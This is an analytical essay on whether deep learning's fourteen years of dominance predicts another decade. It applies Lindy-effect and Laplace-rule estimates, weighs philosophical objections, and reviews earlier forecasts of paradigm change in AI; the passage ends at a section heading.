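# Whether the long stability of machine learning's methods predicts another decade of them

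## What has stayed the same in machine learning, and since when

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program gets its abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Since about 2012, most of the field's progress has come from deep learning, a family of methods that train large neural networks using a procedure called gradient descent. Many forecasts about AI rely, openly or not, on the inference that these methods will last another decade because they have been stable for more than a decade already.

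Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, looked at 25 years of research and suggested that the era of deep learning might be ending. Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told VentureBeat that rapid progress would continue and speed up. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said he expected deep learning to keep progressing, but from different sources than before. Growth in scale had carried the field from the language model GPT-1 to GPT-3, and large training runs had since come to need more time and infrastructure.

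Sutskever forecasts both stability and change, and the two are compatible. Whether machine learning's methods have been stable depends on what counts as a method, and deciding that takes some knowledge of how these systems work.

### How the systems work

Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* starts from linear regression, which fits a straight line y = ax + b to data. The numbers a and b are the parameters, and each choice of them gives one candidate model. A performance metric, here the squared gap between the true and predicted y, ranks the candidates. For a straight line, a formula gives the best a and b directly.

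Neural networks have no such formula, so their builders search. Gradient descent is the search procedure, and the straight line is enough to show it. Suppose a = 3 and b = 1, and the data contain a point with x = 2 and y = 10. The model predicts 7, so the squared error is 9. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each parameter: −12 for a and −6 for b, which means that raising either one reduces the error. Now move each parameter against its slope by a hundredth of the slope's size. That makes a = 3.12 and b = 1.06, the prediction rises to 7.3, and the squared error falls to 7.29. Then repeat. In general, with θ for all the parameters, L for the error and η for the step size:

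θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

A neural network can represent relationships that a straight line can't. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a function with a bend in it. Without the bend, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. The weights are the parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A "deep" network is one with many layers.

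The transformer, introduced in 2017, is one way to arrange such a network. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The transformer's central operation, attention, allows the network to use information from other tokens when it processes each one. This helps with a sentence such as "The bridge that the engineers inspected was closed", where the verb has to agree with "bridge", five words back, and not with the nearer "engineers". For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Training sets the parameters that determine how relevant one token is to another. Recurrent networks, the earlier standard for text, processed a sentence one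 word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer in training processes all positions at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. The usual error measure is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 1.39 if p was a quarter and 0.69 if it was a half. The text doesn't need to be labeled, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that follows.

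Reasoning training comes later. Developers give the pretrained model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and have it write out its steps. A program checks the final answer, and training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely and the others less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score instead of a worked example. The model is still a transformer, and it is still trained by gradient descent.

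### One history at five levels

The table gives each level a start date, meaning roughly when it became the leading approach, and its age in December 2026.

| Level | What stays fixed at this level | Start | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | Abilities come from examples, not hand-written rules | 1990s, gradually | about 30 years |
| Deep learning | Many-layered neural networks and gradient descent | 2012 | 14 years |
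| Transformers | Attention as the core of the network | 2017 | 9 years |
| Large-scale text pretraining | Next-token prediction on vast bodies of text | about 2018 to 2020 | 6 to 8 years |
| Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 2024 | 2 years |

These dates depend on what counts as the start. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from 2026, dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old. The more usual date is 2012, the year of a breakthrough in image recognition. Counting from invention gives a much longer history, since the same post dates neural networks to the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron, a direct ancestor of today's networks, to 1967. But the inference depends on how long the method has been dominant, and for most of that time it was not.

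The basic method of deep learning stayed the same between 2012 and 2026. Developers still train layered networks by adjusting their weights through gradient descent. Almost everything else is different. The best-known system of 2012 sorted photographs into categories after training on labelled examples, while its successors write software and are trained in several stages on very different kinds of data. More specific methods went through four large changes in those fourteen years: transformers, text pretraining, the training on human ratings that produced the chatbots of 2022, and reasoning training. At that rate, the next decade would bring about three more.

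So the same inference, run on the same years, predicts a decade without change at one level and several upheavals at another. The two predictions are compatible. What goes wrong is borrowing the stability of the upper level to support a claim about the lower one, say that the systems of 2036 will be larger versions of today's chatbots. (Most of the four changes were additions, to be fair. Reasoning training sits on top of pretraining and did not push it out. Only the transformer displaced an established rival.)

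### Is deep learning a paradigm?

Writers on AI often call deep learning a paradigm. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word this sense in his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, which opposed the view that science accumulates steadily. Kuhn used it to mean the framework of theory and practice that a field takes for granted. Within a paradigm, scientists do "normal science", solving puzzles and adding detail without questioning the foundations. Results that the framework cannot accommodate, which Kuhn called anomalies, build up until a revolution replaces the framework and normal science resumes.

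Kuhn's account fits machine learning in part, since much work in the field is puzzle-solving inside a framework that few researchers question. His account of how frameworks end fits badly. Kuhn restricted the term "paradigm" to the natural sciences, where a paradigm includes claims about what the world is like, and an observation can contradict a claim. Deep learning makes few claims of that sort. When a network fails at a task, the failure shows only that this network, with this training, does not do the task. An engineering method loses its place when something else does the job better or with fewer resources, and engineers can usually check that by running both. They can also combine methods freely and keep using old ones, such as linear regression.

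The philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes fits machine learning rather better. In his account, a programme has a hard core that its members protect and an outer belt that they revise as needed. Several programmes can run side by side, and one that has stopped progressing may recover, as neural networks did. Here "paradigm" means only the shared methods that a field builds on, always at a stated level.

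### Three claims in one

Even with the level fixed, "another decade of the same" can mean different things. *Persistence* means that a method stays dominant for a stated period. *Continued progress* means that capabilities keep rising at about the recent rate, whatever method produces them. *Sufficiency* means that the present method can reach transformative AI, AI whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution's, without a fundamentally new idea.

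Persistence and progress have gone together in deep learning since 2012, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Jet airliners have dominated long-distance travel since the 1960s, yet they cruise at about the same speed as they did then. Machine translation kept improving after 2017 even though transformers displaced recurrent networks within a few years. The wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether transformers will still lead in 2027 concerns only persistence.

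Progress can also depend on things other than the method. The essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* traces the advances of the 2010s to the revival of neural networks, together with specialised hardware and with open-source software that let far more people use them. A method may stay in use while the hardware it runs on stops improving.

Sufficiency is the most demanding claim, and it can be false even if the others are true. According to Astral Codex Ten, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) may come from deep learning but not from large language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. If LeCun is right, language models could stay in use and improve every year for another decade without becoming AGI. It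 is also possible that the present method could produce AGI, but a cheaper one might do so first.

### Two ways for dominance to end

A method can lose its dominance by reaching a plateau or by being replaced. A plateau is a lasting slowdown in the method's progress, whether or not a successor exists. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, for example, disappointed their backers before machine learning took over. Replacement happens when another method overtakes one that may still be improving, as recurrent networks were when transformers passed them.

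A plateau delays transformative AI, but replacement may leave the date unchanged or bring it closer, since developers switch to a new method because it works better. A forecaster who gives transformers a 50% chance of losing their lead by 2036 has therefore said very little about what AI will be able to do that year, unless they also say how much of the 50% is for a plateau and how much is for replacement.

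An Astral Codex Ten post argues that leading laboratories will not risk a new approach while more computing power still improves language models' results. Once those improvements stop, according to the post, the laboratories will try existing alternatives, and after a few months of confusion progress will resume from where it left off.

This is possible, but the record gives it mixed support. The transformer arrived before its predecessor had stalled. A good idea can also take decades to succeed, as the 45 years between the multi-layer perceptron and the breakthrough of 2012 show. The post's answer is that most of the delay between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the scaled-up hardware now exists. That would shorten the wait for a successor that runs well on the same chips and learns from existing data, but not for one that needs chips or data that aren't yet available.

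### "Prosaic" AGI

In November 2016, before the transformer existed, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of building systems that try to do what people want), stated the sufficiency claim early and clearly. He wrote that it now seemed possible to build "prosaic" AGI, a system that could replicate human behaviour and be built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would find out which approach succeeded and fill in many details, but would discover nothing that changed the basic picture.

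His reasons were modest. He saw no convincing argument that it was impossible, and he noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He added that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way for AGI to work could easily have given a 10 to 20% probability to the same cluster of methods.

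He wrote only that the chance of people building prosaic AGI was more than 10%. That was enough for his aim of telling alignment researchers what to work on, especially as the prosaic route would leave them the least time. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036.

He went further in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said that with enough computing power, existing techniques would almost certainly produce general intelligence, because evolution had produced it by a similar process of blind variation and selection. A naive comparison with evolution suggested that this would take about 20 orders of magnitude more computing power than the experiments of the day used, though he thought less might be enough. On this view, whether existing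 techniques suffice depends on how much computing power is available. He suggested that some traits may take too much computation to find by search. If curiosity, for example, is useful only over a whole lifetime, then testing each new version requires simulating many lifetimes.

He stayed cautious about whether the methods would reach human-level AI in practice. He gave a "somewhat less than 50%" chance that the current wave of enthusiasm would keep rising until then. He could equally imagine a plateau, in which robotics and other applications earned hundreds of billions of dollars and then "things are gonna dry up" well short of that level.

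The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked how much a technique could change before it stopped being current machine learning. Christiano replied that alignment research should hold fixed something very general: a broad class of models, an objective, and a process that searches the class for a model that scores well on the objective. A future system could look quite different to the machine learning researchers of 2018 and still fit that description.

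Every change in the lower rows of the table passes this test, so developments since 2016 fit Christiano's idea, though his description covers so much that they could hardly have failed to. That level of generality is sensible for someone who wants safety techniques to outlast the next architecture, but it is too coarse to help predict whether today's training recipe will reach transformative AI if developers simply scale it up. Researchers had to find transformers, text pretraining and reasoning training one at a time, and by Christiano's standard none of them counts as a change of method.

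## Estimating how long something will last from how long it has lasted

A forecaster who knew only that deep learning had been the leading method of machine learning for 14 years could still estimate its chance of leading for another ten. The usual formula gives 58%. The idea behind the formula is called the Lindy effect. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982, after an anecdote from Lindy's delicatessen about predicting a comedian's future career from the comedian's past exposure. In its broad form, the effect is only that things with a longer past tend to have a longer future. The version that produces percentages requires stricter assumptions, which are easiest to see in a derivation.

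### Deriving the formula

In 1969 the physicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall and used its age to predict how much longer it would stand. He had no reason to think he had come at a special point in the wall's life, so he treated his visit as a random moment between its beginning and its end. Call the age of a thing t and its total lifespan T. If the moment is random, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + s). And a random fraction has a chance x of falling below x. So:

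chance of lasting s more years = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. This is the Lindy estimate. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, a range to which the formula gives a 50% chance. The wall fell 20 years later.

Pierre-Simon Laplace had reached nearly the same result in 1814 without any random visits. He imagined an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time, putting each back, and gets white on the first n draws. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the next ball is white with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the one after that is white with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying these probabilities over m further draws gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that all of them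 are white. With one draw a year, deep learning's 14 years give it a 15/25, or 60%, chance of lasting ten more.

The two extra percentage points come from the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Counting the decade as a single trial gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade, while counting it as ten yearly trials gives 52%. As the trials get shorter, the probability approaches t/(t + s), which is Gott's formula and equals a half in this example.

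Neither Gott nor Laplace explained why real things would behave like this. The philosopher Toby Ord came closer, using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. A radioactive atom has a known, constant hazard rate, so its age doesn't help predict when it will decay. Age does help when the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose 1,000 methods each run a 20% risk of losing their lead every year, and another 1,000 run a 2% risk. In the first year the average risk is 11%. After 14 years about 44 of the high-risk methods and 754 of the low-risk ones are left, so a method picked from the survivors is probably low-risk, and the average risk for the following year is 3%. The average falls because most of the high-risk methods are gone, even though no individual method has become safer.

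Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, does the same with a continuous range of rates. If the hazard rate k is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K, the chance of surviving to age t is the average of e^(−kt) over that range:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is tiny and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). Dividing S(t + s) by S(t) gives the chance that something already t years old lasts another s years. K cancels, leaving t/(t + s) again. The effective hazard rate is then 1/t, or about 7% a year at age 14 and 5% at age 20, even though the true rate is constant. The effective rate can also fall with age for things that wear out, as it does when the true hazard rises as a power of age and only its scale is unknown.

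Different assumptions add an exponent to the formula:

chance of lasting s more years = (t/(t + s))^a

Gott's version has a = 1. Mandelbrot wanted the *mean* remaining life to equal the age, and that requires a = 2. So does a hazard that rises in proportion to age with an unknown scale. The two versions are incompatible. With a = 1 the mean remaining life is infinite, because a few enormous lifespans dominate the average, and with a = 2 the median remaining life is only about 0.41 times the age. (Nassim Taleb, who popularised the Lindy effect, has suggested a mechanism in which a thing's robustness wanders at random until it hits a floor. That makes a equal to a half, and the median remaining life three times the age.)

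### The figures for machine learning

The percentages below are calculated from the formula and cover the ten years after December 2026. The age of transformers is measured from mid-2017, and the age of reasoning training from September 2024.

| Method | Age in years | Chance of ten more, a = 1 | Chance of ten more, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | about 30 | 75% | 56% |
| Deep learning | 14 | 58% | 34% |
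| Transformers | 9.5 | 49% | 24% |
| Large-scale text pretraining | about 7 | 41% | 17% |
| Reasoning training | 2.25 | 18% | 3% |

All of these are estimates of persistence, so they have no bearing on how good the systems of 2036 will be.

Deep learning has a 76% chance of keeping its lead if the exponent a is one half, which is Taleb's value. It probably keeps its lead if a = 1 and probably loses it if a = 2. We can't tell from deep learning's history which value is right, because a describes how lifespans vary across many things of the same kind, and deep learning is a single case that hasn't ended. The formula alone therefore gives a chance anywhere from about a third to three quarters, a range too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

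Sevilla and Erdil also give a formula for events that recur. If an event has happened S times in a fixed period of t years, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next s years is (t/(t + s))^(S + 1). Machine learning has gone through four large changes in the 14 years since 2012, so the exponent is 5. This gives a 7% chance that today's full recipe will gain no major new part by 2036, compared with the 58% chance, based on the same 14 years, that deep learning will still lead then.

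### Calibration and accuracy

Gott published his argument in 1993 and tested it on things that existed at the time. His standard prediction is that, with 95% probability, a thing will last for between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age longer. Ord reports that 44 Broadway plays were running when the paper appeared, and that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their predicted intervals. Of the 313 world leaders then in power, 94% left office within theirs, assuming that none of the few who remained would stay past the age of 100.

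Those are good scores, but the intervals are very wide. The one for deep learning would run from about four months to 546 years. The physicist Carlton Caves complained to Physics World that anybody could have written down such long time scales and had the same success.

A deeper problem with these tests is that almost anything would pass them. Suppose that on every birthday of a woman who dies at 80, someone estimates that she has as many years left as she has already lived. The estimate is too low until she is 40 and too high afterwards, so it errs in each direction half the time. The same is true for someone who dies at any other age, and hence for any population. Ord concludes that the Lindy estimate is well calibrated whatever the true pattern of lifespans. Gott found that, according to the world's actuarial tables, 96% of people would die within his 95% intervals.

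But the method is unsuitable for predicting how long people will live. It gives a ten-year-old another ten years and a 70-year-old another 70. An actuary's median is equally likely to be too high or too low, and its errors are far smaller. The Lindy estimate matches the median, and so is accurate as well as calibrated, only if lifespans follow the curve with a = 1.

The essay *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the estimate on one dead technology, the roofed carts in which swimmers used to change on the beach. They were in use from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Doubling their current age would have predicted their total lifespan to within 25% only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time they were in use. The fraction would be the same for anything that ends. Even the best multiplier reported in the essay, 1.25 times the age, was that accurate for only 40% of the carts' history.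 Someone asking in 2026 how long deep learning will last is in the same position as someone who asked about bathing machines in an arbitrary year. They get one estimate of one lifespan, so it helps them little that the method is calibrated across all possible askers.

A better test would record predictions in advance for many things of the same kind. Sempere (2023) set up such a test in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, using 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures. He used only their ages to predict, with 90% confidence, that mathematicians would resolve between 6 and 16 of them in three years and between 23 and 40 in ten. A reader pointed out that the fates of conjectures are correlated, so the experiment is closer to one observation than to 206. Correlation is a greater concern for AI methods, which compete for the same chips and researchers.

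### When the effect disappears

Ord's derivation requires that the hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some minimum, the Lindy effect fades with age, because further survival can't lower the estimated risk below that minimum. If every leading method in a fast-moving field has at least a 5% chance of losing its place each year, then no method, however old, has more than a 60% chance of leading for another decade. This would leave the 58% estimate for deep learning roughly unchanged but rule out the 75% estimate for learning from data.

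The effect also disappears when the hazard rises exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. The hazard for deep learning may rise this way too, if the chance of finding a successor depends on the amount of research and research grows exponentially. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a LessWrong post, objected on similar grounds to using Laplace's urn to predict AGI. The urn's contents are the same at every draw, whereas technology presumably improves and makes success more likely each year. But most of the growing research effort goes into improving deep learning itself, which raises the standard a successor has to beat. It isn't obvious which of these matters more, and deep learning's age doesn't help us decide.

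### Caves's objection

Someone who walks into a lecture at a random moment is as likely to be in its first half as in its second, so there is an even chance that it will go on for at least as long as it already has. But if the visitor knows that the lecture began 40 minutes ago and that lectures there last 50 minutes, the chance of another 40 minutes is far below half.

This is the mistake of which Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accuses Gott. The statement about random moments is true of a thing whose age the observer doesn't know. Once the age is known, the prediction depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last. They should discard every lifespan shorter than the present age and keep the rest in proportion. If Π(t) is the prior chance of lasting at least t years, the chance of s more years is

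Π(t + s)/Π(t)

and this equals t/(t + s) only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t. In that case half as many things reach 20 years as reach 10, and half as many again reach 40. Such a belief contains no characteristic time scale: the predictions have the same form for something ten minutes old as for something ten centuries old. Caves accepts that Gott's rule is the best available when nobody can identify a time scale. For most human institutions and creations, he thinks, it is easy to identify one.

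He tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he asked people in his physics department about their pets and got details of 24 dogs, six of them more than ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. If the formula held for those dogs, Gott could have expected to win $3,000. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule was meant for a dog picked at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, before any reached twice its age.

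Caves also applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that in 2008 had gone a century without winning the World Series. Gott's formula gives them an even chance of at least another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 teams has an equal chance every year, the figure is 3.5%. Players retire and owners sell up on much shorter time scales than a century, and there was no reason for the drought's length to predict its future. (The Cubs won in 2016.)

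Philosophers have been kinder to Gott. Bradley Monton was a co-author of Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, which attacked the reasoning, but by January 2005 he had decided that it was mostly right in the absence of other information. He then defended it with Brian Kierland. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers. One geyser has been shooting for ten minutes and another for years. It would be odd to expect both to stop equally soon. They read Gott as offering a rule for cases like this, where there are no data on lifespans, and think that he said so often enough. (They concede that he sometimes forgot it, as when he recommended the formula for predicting how long one's relationship will last.)

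Caves's correction assumes that the prior belief covers everything of a kind that has ever existed. Longer-lived things are more likely to be around at any given time, and allowing for that cancels the information in the present age. Monton and Kierland also reply to this point, arguing that a prior may just as reasonably describe the things that exist now, in which case the information isn't cancelled. If that reply works, Gott's derivation holds for the ignorant visitor, but it doesn't help anybody who knows how long dogs live.

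Their observation that age can be informative even where the formula is wrong is more useful for AI. It is reasonable to expect a couple married for decades to stay married longer than a couple married for a few weeks, even though nobody should give the newlyweds an even chance of divorcing within weeks. On the same grounds, deep learning is probably a safer bet than reasoning training to last until 2036. That ranking doesn't depend on a or on the percentages in the table.

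### How much a forecaster already knows

Monton and Kierland report that the philosopher Elliott Sober advised people without data to go and get some. They reply, reasonably, that people can use the estimate until they have data. But machine learning forecasters already have some data. They know roughly why developers use neural networks, what the hardware costs and what happened to earlier approaches.

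Laplace's own example has the same weakness. He applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule starts by treating all possible frequencies of sunrise as equally likely, while anyone who understands how the sun works has reason not to.

The formula does worst on the youngest methods. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Reasoning training meets both conditions. It is 27 months old, and the formula uses only that age to give it an even chance of disappearing within the next 27 months. A forecaster who knows that the leading laboratories have built their current systems around it would surely expect it to last longer. Fourteen years of deep learning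 is more evidence, but it is still only one run.

The rule also assumes that the moment of asking is random. Gott warned his readers not to attend a wedding and announce, one minute after the vows, that the marriage had less than 39 minutes to go, since guests come to a wedding precisely because it is the beginning. People also ask about AI methods at moments that are far from random. Interest in reasoning training surged when it was new, so the rule would make it seem more fragile than it is. If public interest in deep learning peaks near the end of its dominance, the rule will overestimate how much longer that dominance will last.

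Monton and Kierland limit this objection with another geyser example, in which a park ranger brings visitors just as the geyser shoots purple liquid. The visitors arrive at a special moment, but they don't know whether purple liquid comes early or late in an eruption, so they have no reason to change the estimate. Likewise, a surge of interest in AI matters only if surges tend to come at a particular stage. Ord's approach, which treats the hazard rate as unknown, avoids most of the difficulty because it doesn't require a random moment. It requires only real uncertainty about the rate and a method that could have failed by now.

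### Alexander's default for AI trends

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He was responding to people who answer any steep AI trend by saying that all exponential curves eventually flatten, an argument that has often accompanied premature forecasts of a plateau. He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it, but he offers the Lindy estimate as the default for people who distrust every attempt to do that. Most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so it has lasted seven years and, by that estimate, should last about seven more on average. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

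The arithmetic is right for a = 1, since 1 − 7/9 is 22%. With a = 2 the figure would be 40%. "On average" has to mean the median here, because the mean is infinite when a = 1. Alexander admits this is shaky and says he doesn't know what it would even mean for AI trends to follow a Pareto distribution, the family of curves the formula comes from.

Alexander's seven years measure continued progress, so they can't be compared with deep learning's fourteen. The horizon matters more. Under his rule the trend will probably continue for two years, but its chance of continuing for ten is only 7/17, or 41%. Anyone who adopts the rule should therefore think the trend somewhat more likely than not to change before 2036. Alexander describes the rule as an estimate of when a trend *changes shape*, so the remaining 59% includes the chance of an acceleration as well as a plateau.

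From this he argues that someone who claims AI capabilities will never reach some frightening level has to offer a model of the process, with figures for data centre growth and algorithmic progress, and explain where it departs from existing work such as the AI Futures Timeline Model. If they instead treat AI as a black box, they have to explain why their forecast differs from the Lindy estimate.

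That is fair to the person he has in mind, who is confident of a plateau and has only a slogan to offer. It is less fair to a sceptic who thinks the trend will probably break within ten years, since the default implies the same thing. Anyone confident of another decade of progress bears an equal burden, and can't get that confidence from a black box either. Whether the trend reaches a given level before it breaks depends on how far away the level is, and the trend's age contains no information about that.

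### What to count, and from when

The analyst has to choose a start date for the formula. Dating modern deep learning from 2010 instead of 2012 raises its estimated chance of lasting ten more years from 58% to 62%, and dating it from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 raises it to 86%. The choice should depend on the question. A forecast of when deep learning will stop leading has to count from when it began to lead. The 1967 date suits the question of whether anyone will still be using neural networks in 2036, though 86% seems, if anything, too low for that.

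It is harder to decide what kind of thing deep learning is. The 58% would be the same for a restaurant, a law or a marriage of the same age, and for a 14-year-old dog's chance of reaching 24. A critic of *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI*, an online essay that used Gott's reasoning to date the arrival of AGI, objected that it would give about the same answer for any event that ends a period of similar length. A better forecast has to compare deep learning with things of its own kind whose lifespans are known. But deep learning is an approach to AI, an engineering technique, a research fashion and an object of heavy investment, and these don't last equally long. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of a single event depends on the class in which one places it, and often no class is clearly the right one.

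The choice of class can even decide whether the Lindy effect exists. Ord gives the example of radioactive atoms. Each isotope decays at a fixed rate, so if we know an atom's isotope, its age doesn't help predict when it will decay. If we don't know the isotope, age does help, because an atom that has lasted a long time probably belongs to a stable one. This is a counterexample to Taleb's claim that the effect applies at every level, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Similarly, age might help predict which broad approaches to AI will last, but not which methods will last within a narrow class such as variants of the transformer.

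The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic difficulty in 1955. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The record fits both descriptions, but they lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. So an unbroken record supports a prediction only under a particular description, which has to come from something other than the record.

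Machine learning's record has rival descriptions that, unlike grue, are quite natural. Since 2012 the leading systems have been layered networks trained by gradient descent. They have also been the systems that made the best use of the graphics chips on sale. Both patterns have held for 14 years without exception, so the formula gives each a 58% chance of lasting another decade. But if somebody builds a cheaper kind of chip on which another method runs better, the first description predicts that deep learning will stay in the lead, and the second predicts that it will fall behind.

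Goodman answered that people should prefer descriptions that have worked well in past predictions, which favours green over grue. This helps less with the chips, since engineers have long made successful predictions in both sets of terms. Grue is a problem for every inference from past to future, so it doesn't count against the Lindy estimate in particular. But chemistry explains why emeralds are green, which gives a reason to expect the next one to be green too. The equivalent for deep learning would be an account of why developers keep choosing it and of how long they stuck with earlier approaches.

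## How long earlier approaches to AI lasted

AI researchers have changed their leading approach several times since the 1950s. How long those approaches lasted may be a better guide to deep learning's future than its age alone, because they are the most similar approaches whose full duration we know. But the record is short, and historians disagree about how to divide it into periods. The best-known attempts to find a pattern in it led people to expect that deep learning would have lost its lead by now.

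### One technique per decade

Hao and her colleagues downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers, up to 18 November 2018, and tracked how often particular words and methods appeared each year. MIT Technology Review published the analysis in January 2019.

They found three shifts. By the early 2000s, words connected with hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", had become rarer, while "data" and "performance" had become more common. Hao's explanation is that rule-based systems needed too many rules before they could do anything useful. In the early 2010s, neural networks became clearly more popular than other ways of learning from data. After 2015, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo began to beat professional Go players, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly.

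Hao's article listed one dominant technique per decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches (programs that apply logical rules to explicit symbols) in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, two statistical methods of learning from data (Bayesian networks in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s), and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different.

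Of the five changes on that list, only the rise of neural networks is clearly visible in the arXiv papers. The arXiv section starts in 1993, so it can't confirm the changes around 1970, 1980 and 1990. For the next two decades, Hao reports steady competition between several methods, with no separate periods of dominance for Bayesian networks and support vector machines.

Domingos's decade has three years left, but deep learning still led at the end of 2026. MIT Technology Review has also changed its expectations. TechTarget (2026) reported that the magazine's list of what matters in AI that year included "LLMs+", the idea that large language models may be followed by more large language models. The trends in Hao's data held up better than the list of decades. Reinforcement learning kept growing in importance and is now the basis of reasoning training, but it grew within deep learning, not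 as a rival to it.

The claim also got stronger as it spread. In the Futurism article *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, Robitzki wrote that enthusiasm for machine learning research seemed to be dying down, which none of Hao's three trends showed.

### The Stanford panel's forecast

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, the panel described the field as swinging between two approaches. General-purpose methods led in the 1960s and 1970s, expert systems built on hand-coded knowledge overtook them in the 1980s, and general methods returned with deep learning in the 2010s. The panel thought those methods were reaching their limits and that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end".

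One of the panel's reasons was that chips no longer doubled in power every two years, while the computation in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. Nobody can pay for that growth, nearly elevenfold a year, indefinitely. The panel also worried about the carbon footprint of large models. Some problems offered too little data; for example, surgeons had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants worldwide. Changing a single pixel could make an image classifier mistake a bus for a banana, and translation programs handled sentences without understanding them.

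The panel expected these limits to push researchers back towards specialised, hand-designed components. It thought the most progress over the next decade might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. The panel's main example was Dr. Fill, a program that used both and beat every competitor at the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament.

The next panel published its report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, in November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) says the panel attributed the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, meaning the use of ever more computing power and data. So for five years the field did more of what the earlier panel had thought was running out. One could generously count the calculators and checking programs that language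 models now use as a step towards neurosymbolic AI, but these systems still rely mainly on a large neural network.

The 2021 panel was right that such growth couldn't last, and its list of weaknesses was reasonable for the systems of the day. But it wrongly concluded from reasons for a plateau that deep learning would be replaced. Neurosymbolic AI, the replacement it had in mind, hasn't overtaken deep learning.

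The 2026 panel again found that scaling is meeting limits. Constantin (2026), in the *Stanford AI100 report*, identifies these limits as a shortage of new high-quality data and the cost of computation. This time, however, the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning, all of which could happen within deep learning.

Three of deep learning's founders made the opposite forecast in the same year as the earlier panel. TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* (2021) reported that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun rejected combining neural networks with symbolic AI and expected better neural architectures to eventually produce every aspect of human and animal intelligence. The first five years fit their forecast better than the panel's, but because they set no deadline, five years can't settle whether neural networks alone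 are enough.

### What a conference record can show

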